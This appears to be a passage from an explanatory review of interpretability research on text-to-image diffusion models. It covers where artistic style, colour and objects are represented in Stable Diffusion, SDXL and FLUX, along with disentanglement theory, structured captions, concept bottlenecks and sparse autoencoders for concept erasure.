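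*LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) defines style as whatever stays the same across an artist's work while the subjects vary. It uses a sparse autoencoder to list the features in each painting, and counts a feature as style if it is active in at least 60% of the paintings. Water lilies, for example, are strong evidence that a painting is by Monet, but they are also something the painting shows. If a water lily feature is active in 10 of 40 Monets and a brushwork feature in 30, the rule counts the lilies as content and the brushwork as style. But if the 40 paintings all come from Monet's last years and 35 of them show the pond, the lilies count as style too. Panda and colleagues accept that the rule needs a varied collection.

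Dramatic light is hard to classify as either style or content. One catalogue of features lists chiaroscuro, the strong contrast of light and dark, under lighting rather than artistic style. That works for a night scene with one lamp, but less well for a Rembrandt, where the contrast is also part of the painter's style. One could test how a generator treats such light by asking for a beach at noon in Rembrandt's style and checking whether the deep shadows still appear.

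### Tracing style through Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers of Stable Diffusion that matter for style. They took prompts such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh" and added noise to the vector for the artist's name, which ruined the style. Then they copied one layer's activations from an undamaged run into the damaged one at every denoising step. If the picture matched the prompt again, as measured by CLIP, that layer had enough information to restore the style.

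In the U-Net, many layers passed this test, and the set of layers differed between properties. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, a single layer, again the first self-attention layer, restored all four at the last token of the words in question.

Basu and colleagues then removed 50 artists' styles by rewriting one weight matrix in that text-encoder layer, which took less than a second. Erasing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact. The same kind of edit also removed objects and replaced an outdated president, so I think this layer determines what a name refers to rather than storing styles. Cutting the link between "Van Gogh" and swirling brushstrokes may leave the network still able to paint them.

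The U-Net result is more informative about pictures, but the style prompts used only six artists' names and "baroque", so they can't show whether the first self-attention layer handles brushwork, palettes, or everything associated with a famous name.

A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), found no such layer in the text encoders of SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) or DeepFloyd, another diffusion model. It seems to exist only in generators that use a single CLIP text encoder. The researchers also reversed their earlier test by keeping the artist's name in the prompt for most cross-attention layers and replacing it with "painting" for a few neighbouring ones. If the style vanished, the name was needed at those layers to produce it.

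In SDXL, style depended on three layers starting at the 45th of 70, and objects on five layers starting at the 15th. Other models did not have such a wide gap. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the layers for style started at the 8th and those for objects at the 6th, and in version 2.1 both started at the 8th. In DeepFloyd, the location changed from prompt to prompt.

SDXL's style layers overlap with those for "facts", such as who holds a particular office. Both require the network to turn a name or title into an appearance, so these layers may have more to do with names than with style, though nobody has tested this. The follow-up also gives cross-attention a bigger role than the 2023 study did. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 study restored a layer to test whether it was enough by itself, while the follow-up withheld the name to test whether the picture needed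 it there.

### From blocks in SDXL to blocks in FLUX

Two editing tools from 2024, B-LoRA and InstantStyle, treat some of SDXL's blocks as content blocks and others as style blocks. B-LoRA trains one LoRA adapter for content and another for style, so a user can combine the content of one picture with the style of another. The colour and style block that Surkov and colleagues found in SDXL Turbo is consistent with this division.

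In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division in FLUX, a diffusion transformer with 57 blocks. They generated a picture from one prompt but gave some blocks the text vectors of another, then checked which prompt the picture followed.

| Blocks that received the other prompt | Content changed | "Style" changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
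| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |

This result is very clean by the field's standards, but the style prompts changed only a colour word, as in "a photo of a red object". Basu and colleagues had treated colour and style as separate properties, and the layer that restored style in their U-Net didn't restore colour. So blocks 30–57 of FLUX may control colour, and this test doesn't show whether styles such as Impressionism also depend on them.

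The boundary also became less clear when Yang and colleagues trained adapters. An adapter on the content blocks alone often lost the subject's identity or structure. Extending it to blocks 30, 31 and 32 recovered more of the subject each time but also let in more of the style. Some of what makes a subject recognisable, such as a cartoon character's colours, presumably counts as either style or content depending on the definition.

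An image generator can also copy a style's palette without its brushwork. A common way to transfer style without training is to take the attention keys and values from a style picture and use them while generating a new one. In U-Nets, making this attention more selective strengthens the style. In FLUX, according to *MotifFlow* (2026), the same change mostly increases colour contrast and sometimes adds a grid pattern, but the brushwork doesn't develop. The method has to switch off FLUX's information about position, because otherwise each patch would be matched to a particular place in the style picture. Without that information, patches attend less to their neighbours, which makes it harder to form brushstrokes that run across several patches.

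*StyleID++* (2026) swapped the two halves of a style picture and found that, in both SDXL and FLUX, attention to the picture depended partly on where things were in it. Style transfer that uses this attention can therefore copy some of the picture's layout, which is content by most definitions.

### Style as a list of recurring features

Panda and colleagues study the diffusion model's input rather than its blocks. The model, Kandinsky 2.2, receives a CLIP vector of 1,280 numbers that describes a whole picture. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 20,480 features on such vectors from about five million pictures, many of them art. About 32 features are active for a typical picture.

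To name a feature, researchers showed the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the 12 pictures that activate it most, along with a picture of a plain white sphere with the feature added at increasing strengths. The sphere is useful because if it turns into cross-stitch, the stitches can't come from the subject. People then checked the labels and corrected vague ones.

An artist's style profile is the list of features that pass the 60% rule, each with its average strength. Profiles can distinguish artists within a movement. Cézanne and Renoir share many features, for example, but thick brushwork is stronger in Cézanne's profile. To restyle a photograph, Panda and colleagues convert the profile back into a vector and add a multiple of that vector to the photograph's.

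They compared the results with those of B-LoRA, InstantStyle and another transfer tool, StyleShot:

| Method | Generator | Style mismatch (×10⁻⁵) | Match with the artist's name | Content mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LouvreSAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 35.0 |
| InstantStyle | SDXL | 2.48 | 0.25 | 22.9 |
| StyleShot | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.74 | 0.25 | 29.2 |
| B-LoRA | SDXL | 16.3 | 0.21 | 42.5 |

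Both mismatches are computed from an image classifier's activations, and lower is better. The match with the artist's name is a CLIP score, where higher is better. LouvreSAE does best on style but keeps less of the original content than InstantStyle or StyleShot. Panda and colleagues defend this by arguing that an artist's style includes layout, so a faithful transfer should rearrange the scene. Perhaps it should, but then it is hard to say what would count as failing to separate style from content. The comparison also isn't quite even, because LouvreSAE used 40 paintings per artist while InstantStyle used one at a time.

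A related problem is that the style scores probably reflect some of an artist's typical subject matter as well as the manner. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 40% improved both scores, even though the added features recur less often across an artist's work and so fit the paper's own definition of style less well. Panda and colleagues expect the features themselves to mix style and subject matter to some extent, because Impressionist brushwork mostly appears in pictures of landscapes, gardens and parks.

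These findings concern the vector that enters the diffusion model. The evidence about features inside the network still comes from Tinaz and colleagues' style vector, which worked best in the middle denoising steps, and from the features that Shabalin and colleagues found in FLUX. Xu and colleagues report that single features can also suppress a style in diffusion transformers.

### The painters behind the word "painter"

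A style can also enter a picture when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, developed a method called Conceptor that describes a concept in Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a weighted sum of word vectors:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Each $w_i$ is the vector for one entry in the text encoder's vocabulary, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. For the concept "painter", the method works like this:

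1. Stable Diffusion generates 100 pictures of a painter.
2. A small network assigns a weight to each word vector. The full vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, but the researchers use only the 5,000 that best match the pictures according to CLIP.
3. The program adds noise to the pictures, and Stable Diffusion estimates it with the weighted sum in place of the word "painter". Training adjusts the small network to reduce the error. A penalty pushes the sum towards its 50 heaviest words.
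4. The 50 words with the largest weights become the description of the concept.
5. To explain a single picture, the program removes one word at a time and generates the picture again from the same noise. If the new picture is nearly identical according to CLIP, the word stays out.

Of 100 new pictures of painters, 67 depended on at least one famous artist's name. Removing these names completely changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear. In one example, removing "Monet" made the canvas disappear, although the prompt did not mention him.

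Other descriptions depend more on looks than on meaning. A picture of sweet peppers was reduced to "pepper" and "fingers", apparently because the long peppers were shaped like fingers. A snake was reduced to "gecko" and "twisted". These links would be hard to guess from how people use the words.

The descriptions are fairly stable. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the process with new pictures and new starting weights, 72% to 80% of the ten words with the largest weights reappeared. But the method can only describe a concept as a sum of vocabulary entries, and a word can have a different effect in a sum than it has alone. "Link" alone produces the video game character Link, but in the description of a bridge it adds a solid connection between the two sides. Similarly, "Monet" might be the nearest available word for a canvas with visible brushstrokes, and "fingers" for several long things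 side by side.

The weighted sum also helped Stable Diffusion remove noise from new pictures of a concept better than the concept's own word did. The sum therefore describes the pictures well, but it can't be an exact account of what the network does with the word "painter". The experiment shows that pictures of painters resemble what the network produces for famous names, but not that the network looks those names up.

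### A name attached to remembered examples?

A sceptic could argue that a generator prompted with "in the style of Monet" only blends Monet paintings it has memorised. If so, removing those paintings from the training data should remove the style, and the style should transfer poorly to subjects Monet never painted. Somepalli and colleagues have evidence on both points.

"Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models" describes a network that gives each picture a style vector. The network was trained on 511,921 pictures with 3,840 tags for artists, movements and media, and pictures that share a tag end up with similar vectors. To score a generator on an artist, the paper averages the vectors of the artist's paintings and compares the average with the vectors of pictures generated from the artist's name. It takes a score below 0.5 to mean that the style is absent and a score above 0.8 as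 strong evidence that it is present.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated some of the 96 artists tested very well, such as Georges Seurat, and others hardly at all. Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary artist whose name was popular in prompts, scored low, though version 1.4 had captured his style. The researchers learned only after finishing the study that Rutkowski's work had reportedly been left out of the training data for 2.1. This fits the sceptic's account and supports the validity of the score. However, version 2.1 also has a different text encoder from 1.4, so his name may have lost its link to a style that the network could still produce.

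Somepalli and colleagues tested how well artists' styles carried over to new subjects, with mixed results. They searched a large collection for the picture closest in style to each generated one. When the prompt asked only for a painting in an artist's style, the closest picture was labelled with that artist's name 24.5% of the time. The share fell to 10.8% when the prompt asked for a woman, 6.4% for a house and 4.9% for a dog. In pictures of dogs, style scores dropped less for artists who had painted varied subjects, such as Picasso, than for artists like Antoine Blanchard, who is known for Paris street scenes.

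Either the generator imitates Blanchard less well when there is no street, or the score partly measures whether the image contains a street. The second explanation is plausible because the network learned style from artists' names, which could have taught it to associate ponds with Monet. The network also confuses Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who painted many landscapes too, and this fits the second explanation. Still, the network found a painting by the right artist 65% of the time among 1,119 artists, and it did better than 30 untrained people at a simpler matching task.

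An artist's name can affect a picture's subject as well as its style. When the researchers gave SDXL Turbo prompts with two artists' names and no subject, most of the pictures showed women, a common subject for the chosen artists.

Training a generator without the examples is a more direct test. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from scratch on 9.1 million photographs. To exclude art, they removed pictures whose captions mentioned it, then pictures that CLIP scored as similar to it. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. Then they trained a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings. One part of the training loss rewards the adapter for reproducing the paintings when the prompt includes a style phrase, and another penalises it for changing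 the output when the phrase is missing.

In a study with 42 people, participants preferred this model's imitations to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, in 76% of their answers. But this model had an adapter that had just been trained on the artist's paintings. In a fairer comparison, where Stable Diffusion had the same kind of adapter, the two models did about equally well. Stable Diffusion's earlier exposure to millions of artworks therefore added little once both models had a few examples to learn from.

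In a sample of 10,000 training pictures that passed the filter, about 70 contained some kind of art, mostly things like sculptures and logos. None was a painting, but given the sample size, the whole set could plausibly contain up to roughly 2,700 paintings. I doubt that so few, without useful captions, explain the result.

Earlier exposure to art did matter for StyleAligned, a method that involves no training and makes a new picture share attention with a reference picture. It scored 0.47 for style on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the model trained on photographs. A network not trained on art apparently needs some change to its weights before it can copy a style well.

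Ren and colleagues also traced which training pictures had contributed most to the imitations. For a Picasso imitation, the top five were all paintings from the small set of examples. For Matisse and Lichtenstein imitations, they were photographs. This makes it unlikely that the adapter merely replays the paintings, since much of what it needs is already in a network trained on photographs. (How a network learns a new concept from a few examples is a matter for the next section.)

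The results show that a style can be a small, reusable change to a network trained on almost no art, which counts against the strongest version of the sceptic's account. They don't show that Stable Diffusion represents Monet that way, since it had thousands of examples to learn from and training didn't require a compact representation. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) describes a system that produces painting styles without any human art in its training data. Those styles have visible properties but aren't associated with any artist or period.

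### Art historians' categories in image classifiers

Research on generators has focused less on periods and movements. The most detailed study, by Elgammal and colleagues, used image classifiers instead. They trained several to sort 76,921 paintings into 20 styles, such as Baroque, Cubism and Pop Art, and the best got 64% right. They then added narrow layers to make the networks' activations vary along fewer directions, and found that two directions accounted for 60% to 74% of the variation.

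To interpret these directions, the study used five pairs of opposites with which the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin described the change from Renaissance to Baroque. One pair contrasts linear pictures, which have firm outlines, with painterly ones, in which forms merge. Another contrasts scenes arranged in flat planes with those that recede into depth. Art historians rated 1,000 paintings on each pair from 1 to 5.

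In every network, the main direction correlated best with plane versus recession (0.37 to 0.53), and the next one with linear versus painterly (0.26 to 0.48). Elgammal and colleagues conclude that scientific methods can verify Wölfflin's theories about style change. I think that's far too strong, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation and one of 0.3 for less than a tenth. Elgammal and colleagues also suggest that the main direction in one network could be read as the difference between figurative and abstract art, which is at least partly a difference in content.

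The paintings also fell into rough chronological order, although the networks received no dates. In a plot of one network's two main directions, a painting's angle around the centre had a correlation of 0.69 with its date. The style labels carry some information about time, since all the Baroque paintings come from one era, but they don't place Baroque between the Renaissance and Romanticism. That order must come from visual similarities between neighbouring periods.

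In every network, one of the five main directions had almost no correlation with any of Wölfflin's pairs. In one analysis, such a direction separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism, a visible difference that the pairs can't describe, though other terms might.

*WP-CLIP* (2025) uses CLIP to revisit Wölfflin's principles. But none of these studies asked art historians to judge the style directions inside a generator. To test a proposed "painterly" direction, a study could ask art historians to rate portraits and pictures of ponds and dogs generated with and without it, without telling them which were which.

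## How training decides which concepts become separate

If a generator's training pictures show Monet's brushwork mostly in paintings of his pond, it may never learn to use one without the other. The training loss doesn't require it to separate them, so whether it does depends on the pictures, the captions and the design of the network. Some of the clearest evidence comes from tiny diffusion models that draw circles and triangles, because researchers can control exactly which concepts occur together in the training data. Other researchers name the concepts in advance and build them into the training.

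### What pictures alone can't settle

A disentangled representation lets people change one concept at a time. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for arbitrary data, a network can't find such a representation without labels just by learning to compress pictures well. Researchers had hoped for years that it could.

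Suppose that pictures of a room differ in only two ways: how far to the left or right the light is, $a$, and how warm the colour of the wall is, $b$. Each is a random number from the same bell curve around 0, and neither depends on the other. If we plot many rooms with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other, the points form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45°:

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

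A round cloud looks the same from every angle, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent numbers from the same bell curve. A network that describes rooms by $u$ and $v$ can reproduce the pictures exactly as well as one that uses $a$ and $b$, so the pictures can't be used to tell which pair of axes is right. But raising $u$ by 1 raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.71, so the light moves and the wall changes colour at the same time.

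The proof covers any set of independent, continuous factors, not only those that follow bell curves. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, while the probabilities of the pictures stay exactly the same. Collecting more pictures therefore doesn't help distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones.

Real pictures have more structure than a round cloud, and a real network may find some descriptions easier to learn than others. Locatello and colleagues call such built-in preferences inductive biases, and accept that the right ones could be enough in practice, despite the theorem. But the description a network learns would then depend on those preferences, so researchers ought to say what they are.

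They also tested how well the existing preferences worked by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers (ten in this study) and rebuild it. The models covered six methods for separating concepts, seven sets of simple pictures and 50 random starts. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the results. A lucky run with bad settings could easily beat an unlucky run with the best ones, and the researchers couldn't tell good runs from bad without labels. Settings that had worked on another set of pictures beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

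These were small networks without captions, so the result is a weak guide to text-to-image generators.

### Combinations that the network has never seen

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small U-Net diffusion models on pictures that each showed one shape, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Each picture came with three digits instead of a caption, one for each property, so no text encoder could mix up the concepts beforehand. In the basic experiment, the network saw four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. It then had to draw the other four.

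The researchers used three linear probes to judge the shape, colour and size in each finished picture, and multiplied the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_{\text{shape}} \times p_{\text{colour}} \times p_{\text{size}}$$

A network that gets shape, size and colour each right with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If shape and size are always right but colour is right only 10% of the time, the product is 0.1, although the average of the three is 0.7.

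Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the training pictures. Nearly everything was still red at the tenth pass, because most of the training pictures were red. Around the twentieth pass, the network could draw blue shapes that differed from a training picture in only one property. Small blue triangles, which differ from every training picture in at least two properties, appeared suddenly at about the fortieth pass. The network had been able to draw small triangles for a while, so the delay came from learning colour.

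Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. If a network has a chance $p$ of learning each skill at every time step, and needs $n$ skills, the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, the model has a 65% chance of having a given skill after 10 steps and an 88% chance after 20. For three skills together, the chances are 28% and 68%. So some of the suddenness comes from multiplying the scores, and the average rises more smoothly. I think multiplying is fair here, because a small red triangle is the wrong answer to a request for a small blue one.

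A network that had stored each of its four kinds of training picture as a whole couldn't have drawn the other four, so this one must handle colour separately from shape, at least to a degree. But the probes tested finished pictures rather than activations, so the experiment doesn't identify a unit for either colour or shape.

The number of examples also mattered. The network learned to change the colour after the researchers added about 10 pictures of large blue circles to the training set. It needed more examples to change the shape, and could do so only above a threshold number. In tests with photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled by gender, smile and hair colour, the order of learning was partly the same. The network learned male faces, which were rarer in the data, later than female ones. The researchers warn against applying any of these findings directly to large generators.

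### Abilities that prompts can't reach yet

A follow-up by some of the same researchers looked at what decides the order. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, plot a network's progress in what they call concept space, which has one axis per concept. They define the concept signal as how much a picture changes when one concept changes:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

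Here $z$ is the list of concept values and $G$ is the process that turns the list into a picture. If the red and the blue are similar shades, changing the colour hardly alters the pixels, so the signal for colour is weak.

Researchers trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The more the two colours differed, the sooner the models learned colour, and the same was true of size. This fits the earlier suggestion that generators get the placement of light only roughly right because small lighting errors change few pixels.

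Early in training, the networks responded to the unfamiliar request for small blue circles with something close to a familiar picture. They drew small red circles if size had the stronger signal and large blue circles if colour did. Later, their path through concept space turned sharply towards small blue circles.

At that turn, the networks could already draw small blue circles, but ordinary prompts didn't produce them. To get them, the researchers either added the component for "blue" to the vector that carries the prompt into the network or exaggerated the requested colour, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) in amounts of red, green and blue. Both methods worked in all five runs, starting at about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked in only some runs, after about 8,000 steps.

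They also took the component that processes the prompt from a fully trained network and put it into a half-trained one, which then drew the right pictures about as early in training as it had with the other two methods. So the later part of training mostly connected the prompt to an ability the network already had.

The gap can be much longer with real photographs. A model trained on faces still did not draw women with hats from an ordinary prompt after 2 million training steps. Intervening on its representations made it draw them, with accuracy beginning to rise after about 500,000 steps.

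This is better evidence of separate concepts than Okawa's pictures because it includes interventions. But the intervention on "blue" changed the prompt's vector, so it doesn't identify which part of the image network draws blue. The concepts were also designed to be independent, unlike brushwork and ponds.

### When one concept leaks into another

Captions leave out whatever people take for granted. Few captions of strawberries mention that they are red. Park and colleagues show a leading generator producing a red strawberry from the prompt "yellow strawberry".

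To reproduce the problem, the researchers trained networks on circles and triangles, removing the word "red" from varying numbers of the prompts for red triangles. Then they asked for a blue triangle, which the networks had never seen. When they had left every "red" in place, the triangle was blue. As they removed the word from more prompts, the triangle turned purple. When they had removed it from all of them, the triangle came out red, because the networks had learned redness as part of what "triangle" means.

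With half of the words removed, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt gave perfect accuracy after about 1,000 steps. The network can therefore separate the two concepts when the colour is exaggerated enough, and some of the leakage comes from a fault in how the prompt controls the image.

Okawa and colleagues produced an error that was harder to correct. In one training set, one digit of the label was 1 only for small blue triangles. The network drew small triangles whenever that digit was 1, even when the rest of the label specified a circle. Further training on one of the missing combinations didn't correct this. When they added the combinations it had got wrong, the network learned those but forgot others.

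In large generators, a word meant to change one concept can also change others in less obvious ways. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did poorly at drawing pandas in unusual colours, and the colour word changed the background or the lighting instead.

### How captions could break the tie

Captions that mention the concepts can supply the information needed to distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. Suppose that the word "left" in a caption depends only on the position of the light, $a$, and the word "warm" only on the wall, $b$. The original axes then require two links, one between each word and its coordinate, while the rotated axes require four, because both words depend on both $u$ and $v$. A learner that minimizes the number of links between words and visual concepts will therefore use the original axes.

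*Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examines when such recovery is possible. It treats the concepts in the text and the picture as hidden variables, connected by a graph that specifies which affect which. It proves that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover each concept individually rather than as part of a mixture. The conditions don't require a particular formula for how the concepts produce words and pixels, and they allow for both continuous data and discrete data such as words. The paper also presents a text-to-image model with separate textual and visual concepts and sparse links between them, and reports better control than existing methods.

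The proof applies when the data meet its conditions and the learner is set up to recover the variables. It doesn't guarantee the same result for Stable Diffusion or FLUX, which are trained only to lower their loss. In the room example, the argument also fails if every caption with "left" also has "warm", because the words then don't distinguish the two axes.

### Captions with a field for lighting

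Developers of commercial generators have made the training captions longer. A caption such as "a living room at night" does not teach the network to connect any word with the direction of the light. In 2025, the company BRIA AI released FIBO, a generator trained only on long captions with fixed fields. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (Gutflaish, Kachlon et al., 2025) reports that FIBO was trained on 120 million pictures. The language model Gemini 2.5 wrote the captions, which average about 1,160 tokens. The lighting field records the conditions, the direction and the shadows. Other fields cover composition, colour scheme, camera angle, depth of field and focal length.

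The researchers argue that because ordinary captions mention lighting only sometimes, a network trained on them learns to ignore some instructions. In a smaller experiment, they trained on the same pictures with either long structured captions or short ones. The generated pictures' distance from real ones (FID, where lower is better) was 19.0 with long captions and 34.0 with short ones.

Users can also keep the starting noise and change one field, for example from day to evening or from a black mug to a white one, and typically only that aspect of the picture changes. FIBO scored 0.80 on a test of placing objects correctly, compared with 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.77 for Qwen-Image. In another test, each generator recreated a photograph from its caption. People found FIBO's version closer to the original than FLUX.1-dev's in 76.9% of comparisons, and FLUX.1-dev's closer in 8.0%.

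Gutflaish and colleagues credit disentangled representations for the model's ability to change one attribute at a time, but their evidence for this ability is a set of example pictures. A simpler possibility is that the long caption keeps the rest of the picture stable, whatever the network does inside. If a user changes one field in a thousand-word caption, the other 990 or so words still specify the mug, the table and the camera. With a six-word prompt, almost everything is free to vary when one word changes. Comparing the activations before and after a change to the lighting field, across many different scenes, would help to decide between the two explanations.

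It's also unclear whether the structure matters or only the extra detail. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) tested structure directly in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*. They further trained two diffusion models, PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 2, on captions with four parts (subject, setting, aesthetics and camera). One version kept the parts in order, and another shuffled the captions randomly. Training on the ordered captions consistently produced pictures that matched their prompts better, as measured using models that answer questions about pictures.

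The most careful measurements come from ByteDance. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, trained the same generator 15 times on the same pictures and changed only the captions. They measured the information in a caption by how much easier a vision-language model finds it to predict the caption once it has seen the picture. Call this amount $g$. The final training loss followed a straight line:

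$$\text{loss} = 0.4549 - 0.0000845 \times g$$

Describing the same facts in longer prose hardly changed the loss, but adding fields for details such as object positions, scene, depth and relationships lowered it. The score on a test of complex prompts rose from 46.8 with the shortest structured captions to 57.7 with the fullest. Removing the scene field hurt results the most, followed by removing the boxes that mark where objects are.

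None of the 15 runs was repeated. The structured captions had more content as well as more order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Chen, Deng and colleagues measured how much a generator can learn from its captions, and a lower loss doesn't show that the network has put lighting and camera angle into different units.

The approach is spreading nonetheless. The captions for *Cosmos 3* (2026) have a lighting field that covers direction and shadows, and those in the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) specify lighting, style and camera angle. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) uses structured captions only for diagrams, flowcharts and other pictures with many related parts.

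### A layer that has to predict named concepts

Researchers can build separate units for concepts into a generator, rather than relying on good captions to produce them. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) insert a layer in the middle of a generator and train it to predict a list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled. The rest of the generator has to draw the picture from this layer's output. They built versions for GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models.

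*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how this works in a U-Net. The new layer replaces the narrowest part of the network. A classifier inside it estimates the probability of each concept, and another component turns these probabilities into a vector for the enlarging half. To edit a picture, a user overrides a probability, for example by changing "smiling" from 0.1 to 1, and continues the denoising.

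No list of concepts covers everything in a picture, so the layer has an extra, unnamed channel for whatever the list misses (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). The network could also use this channel for the listed concepts, and changing the unit assigned to a concept would then have little effect. To discourage this, Ismail and colleagues added a loss that pushes the unnamed vector to be at right angles to the vectors for the named concepts.

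The named and unnamed vectors can be at right angles and still carry the same information. Suppose the named vector is (1, 0) for light from the left and (−1, 0) for light from the right, while the unnamed vector is (0, 1) and (0, −1), respectively. The two vectors are at right angles in both cases, yet either one is enough to tell which side the light comes from. In a U-Net, the usual shortcuts between the network's two halves could also carry information around the layer.

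The design fixes which number is the network's estimate of each listed concept, such as "smiling", but interventions are still needed to test whether the picture depends on that number. The method also requires labels for every concept, and the original version requires training a generator from scratch. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) avoids training from scratch by adding the layer to an existing generator.

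### New words for a fixed generator

Adding a concept can be much cheaper than this. In textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, the generator and its text encoder stay fixed. Training adjusts only the vector $v$ for one new word, using three to five pictures of, say, a particular toy:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

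Here $c(v)$ is the encoded form of a prompt such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. This is the ordinary noise-removal loss, but training adjusts only the new word's vector and keeps the network fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, that vector has 768 numbers. After training, the user can include the new word in other prompts to show the toy on a beach or in an oil painting.

Because the weights don't change, the original generator must already have been able to draw something like the toy. It had no word for it, much as Park's half-trained networks had no working prompt for small blue circles. The loss falls when the vector describes anything the pictures share, so if the toy stands on the same rug in all five, the vector may come to describe the rug as well.

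Sharon Lee and colleagues addressed that problem in 2023 by choosing the axes first, such as category, colour and material. For each axis, they trained an encoder that turns a picture into a word vector. The encoders were trained so that a fixed generator could rebuild the picture from their combined vectors. With that goal alone, the colour encoder could also encode the category, so the researchers asked a question-answering model what colour was in each picture and trained the encoder to produce a vector close to the one for the answer. With the trained encoders, a user can combine the colour of one picture with the category of another.

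In both methods, the trained part is on the input side of the generator. The results show which instructions the generator can follow, but not how it carries them out.

### One feature for each named concept

Supervised sparse autoencoders work on activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder often spreads one concept over several features, so a researcher who wants to remove the concept of bears has to search for the right combination. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised autoencoder to use a single feature for each of 20 kinds of object and 50 styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

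They start with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and find the feature that distinguishes each concept best. Then they continue the training with an extra loss for every concept that the prompt mentions:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here, $s$ is the strength of the assigned feature before the autoencoder discards weak features. The loss falls from 0.69 at $s = 0$ to 0.05 at $s = 3$, so training pushes the assigned feature to respond strongly. Other loss terms keep most features inactive and discourage object features from rising and falling together with style features.

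To check the result, Cassano and colleagues tried to identify the object from the single best feature. For most of the denoising, this worked nearly as well as using all the features. They also reversed the feature's effect during denoising to erase the object. The table compares the method with SAeUron, which uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

| Result of erasing objects | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
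|---|---|---|
| The erased object is gone | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Other objects are still recognisable | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Styles are still recognisable | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| After erasing nine objects: they are gone | 64.0% | 92.4% |
| After erasing nine objects: other concepts are still recognisable | 48.4% | 60.9% |
| The object stays gone despite an optimised prompt | 34.2% | 57.5% |

This experiment intervenes on a generator and measures the effect, which the work on captions doesn't do. The researchers trained only the autoencoder and left the generator unchanged, so the results don't show that Stable Diffusion itself has one unit per object. The last row of the table shows that when an attacker added five tokens chosen to bring the object back, it reappeared in more than 40% of the pictures, so the generator has ways to draw a bear that don't depend on the bear feature. Erasing nine objects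 also damaged much else, and similar concepts, such as cats and dogs, still interfere with one another.

A "bear" feature could also represent the word "bear" in the prompt rather than the animal's appearance. The labels came from the prompts, and the activations came from the cross-attention blocks, where the prompt enters the image network. Pictures containing bears that the prompt never mentioned would be a good test of this.

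El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, work only with the text encoder's output. They took about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and gave each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten numbers. A block has the same values in every prompt that contains its concept and is all zeros in the others. Training finds these values, along with a matrix that reconstructs the encoder's output from the blocks.

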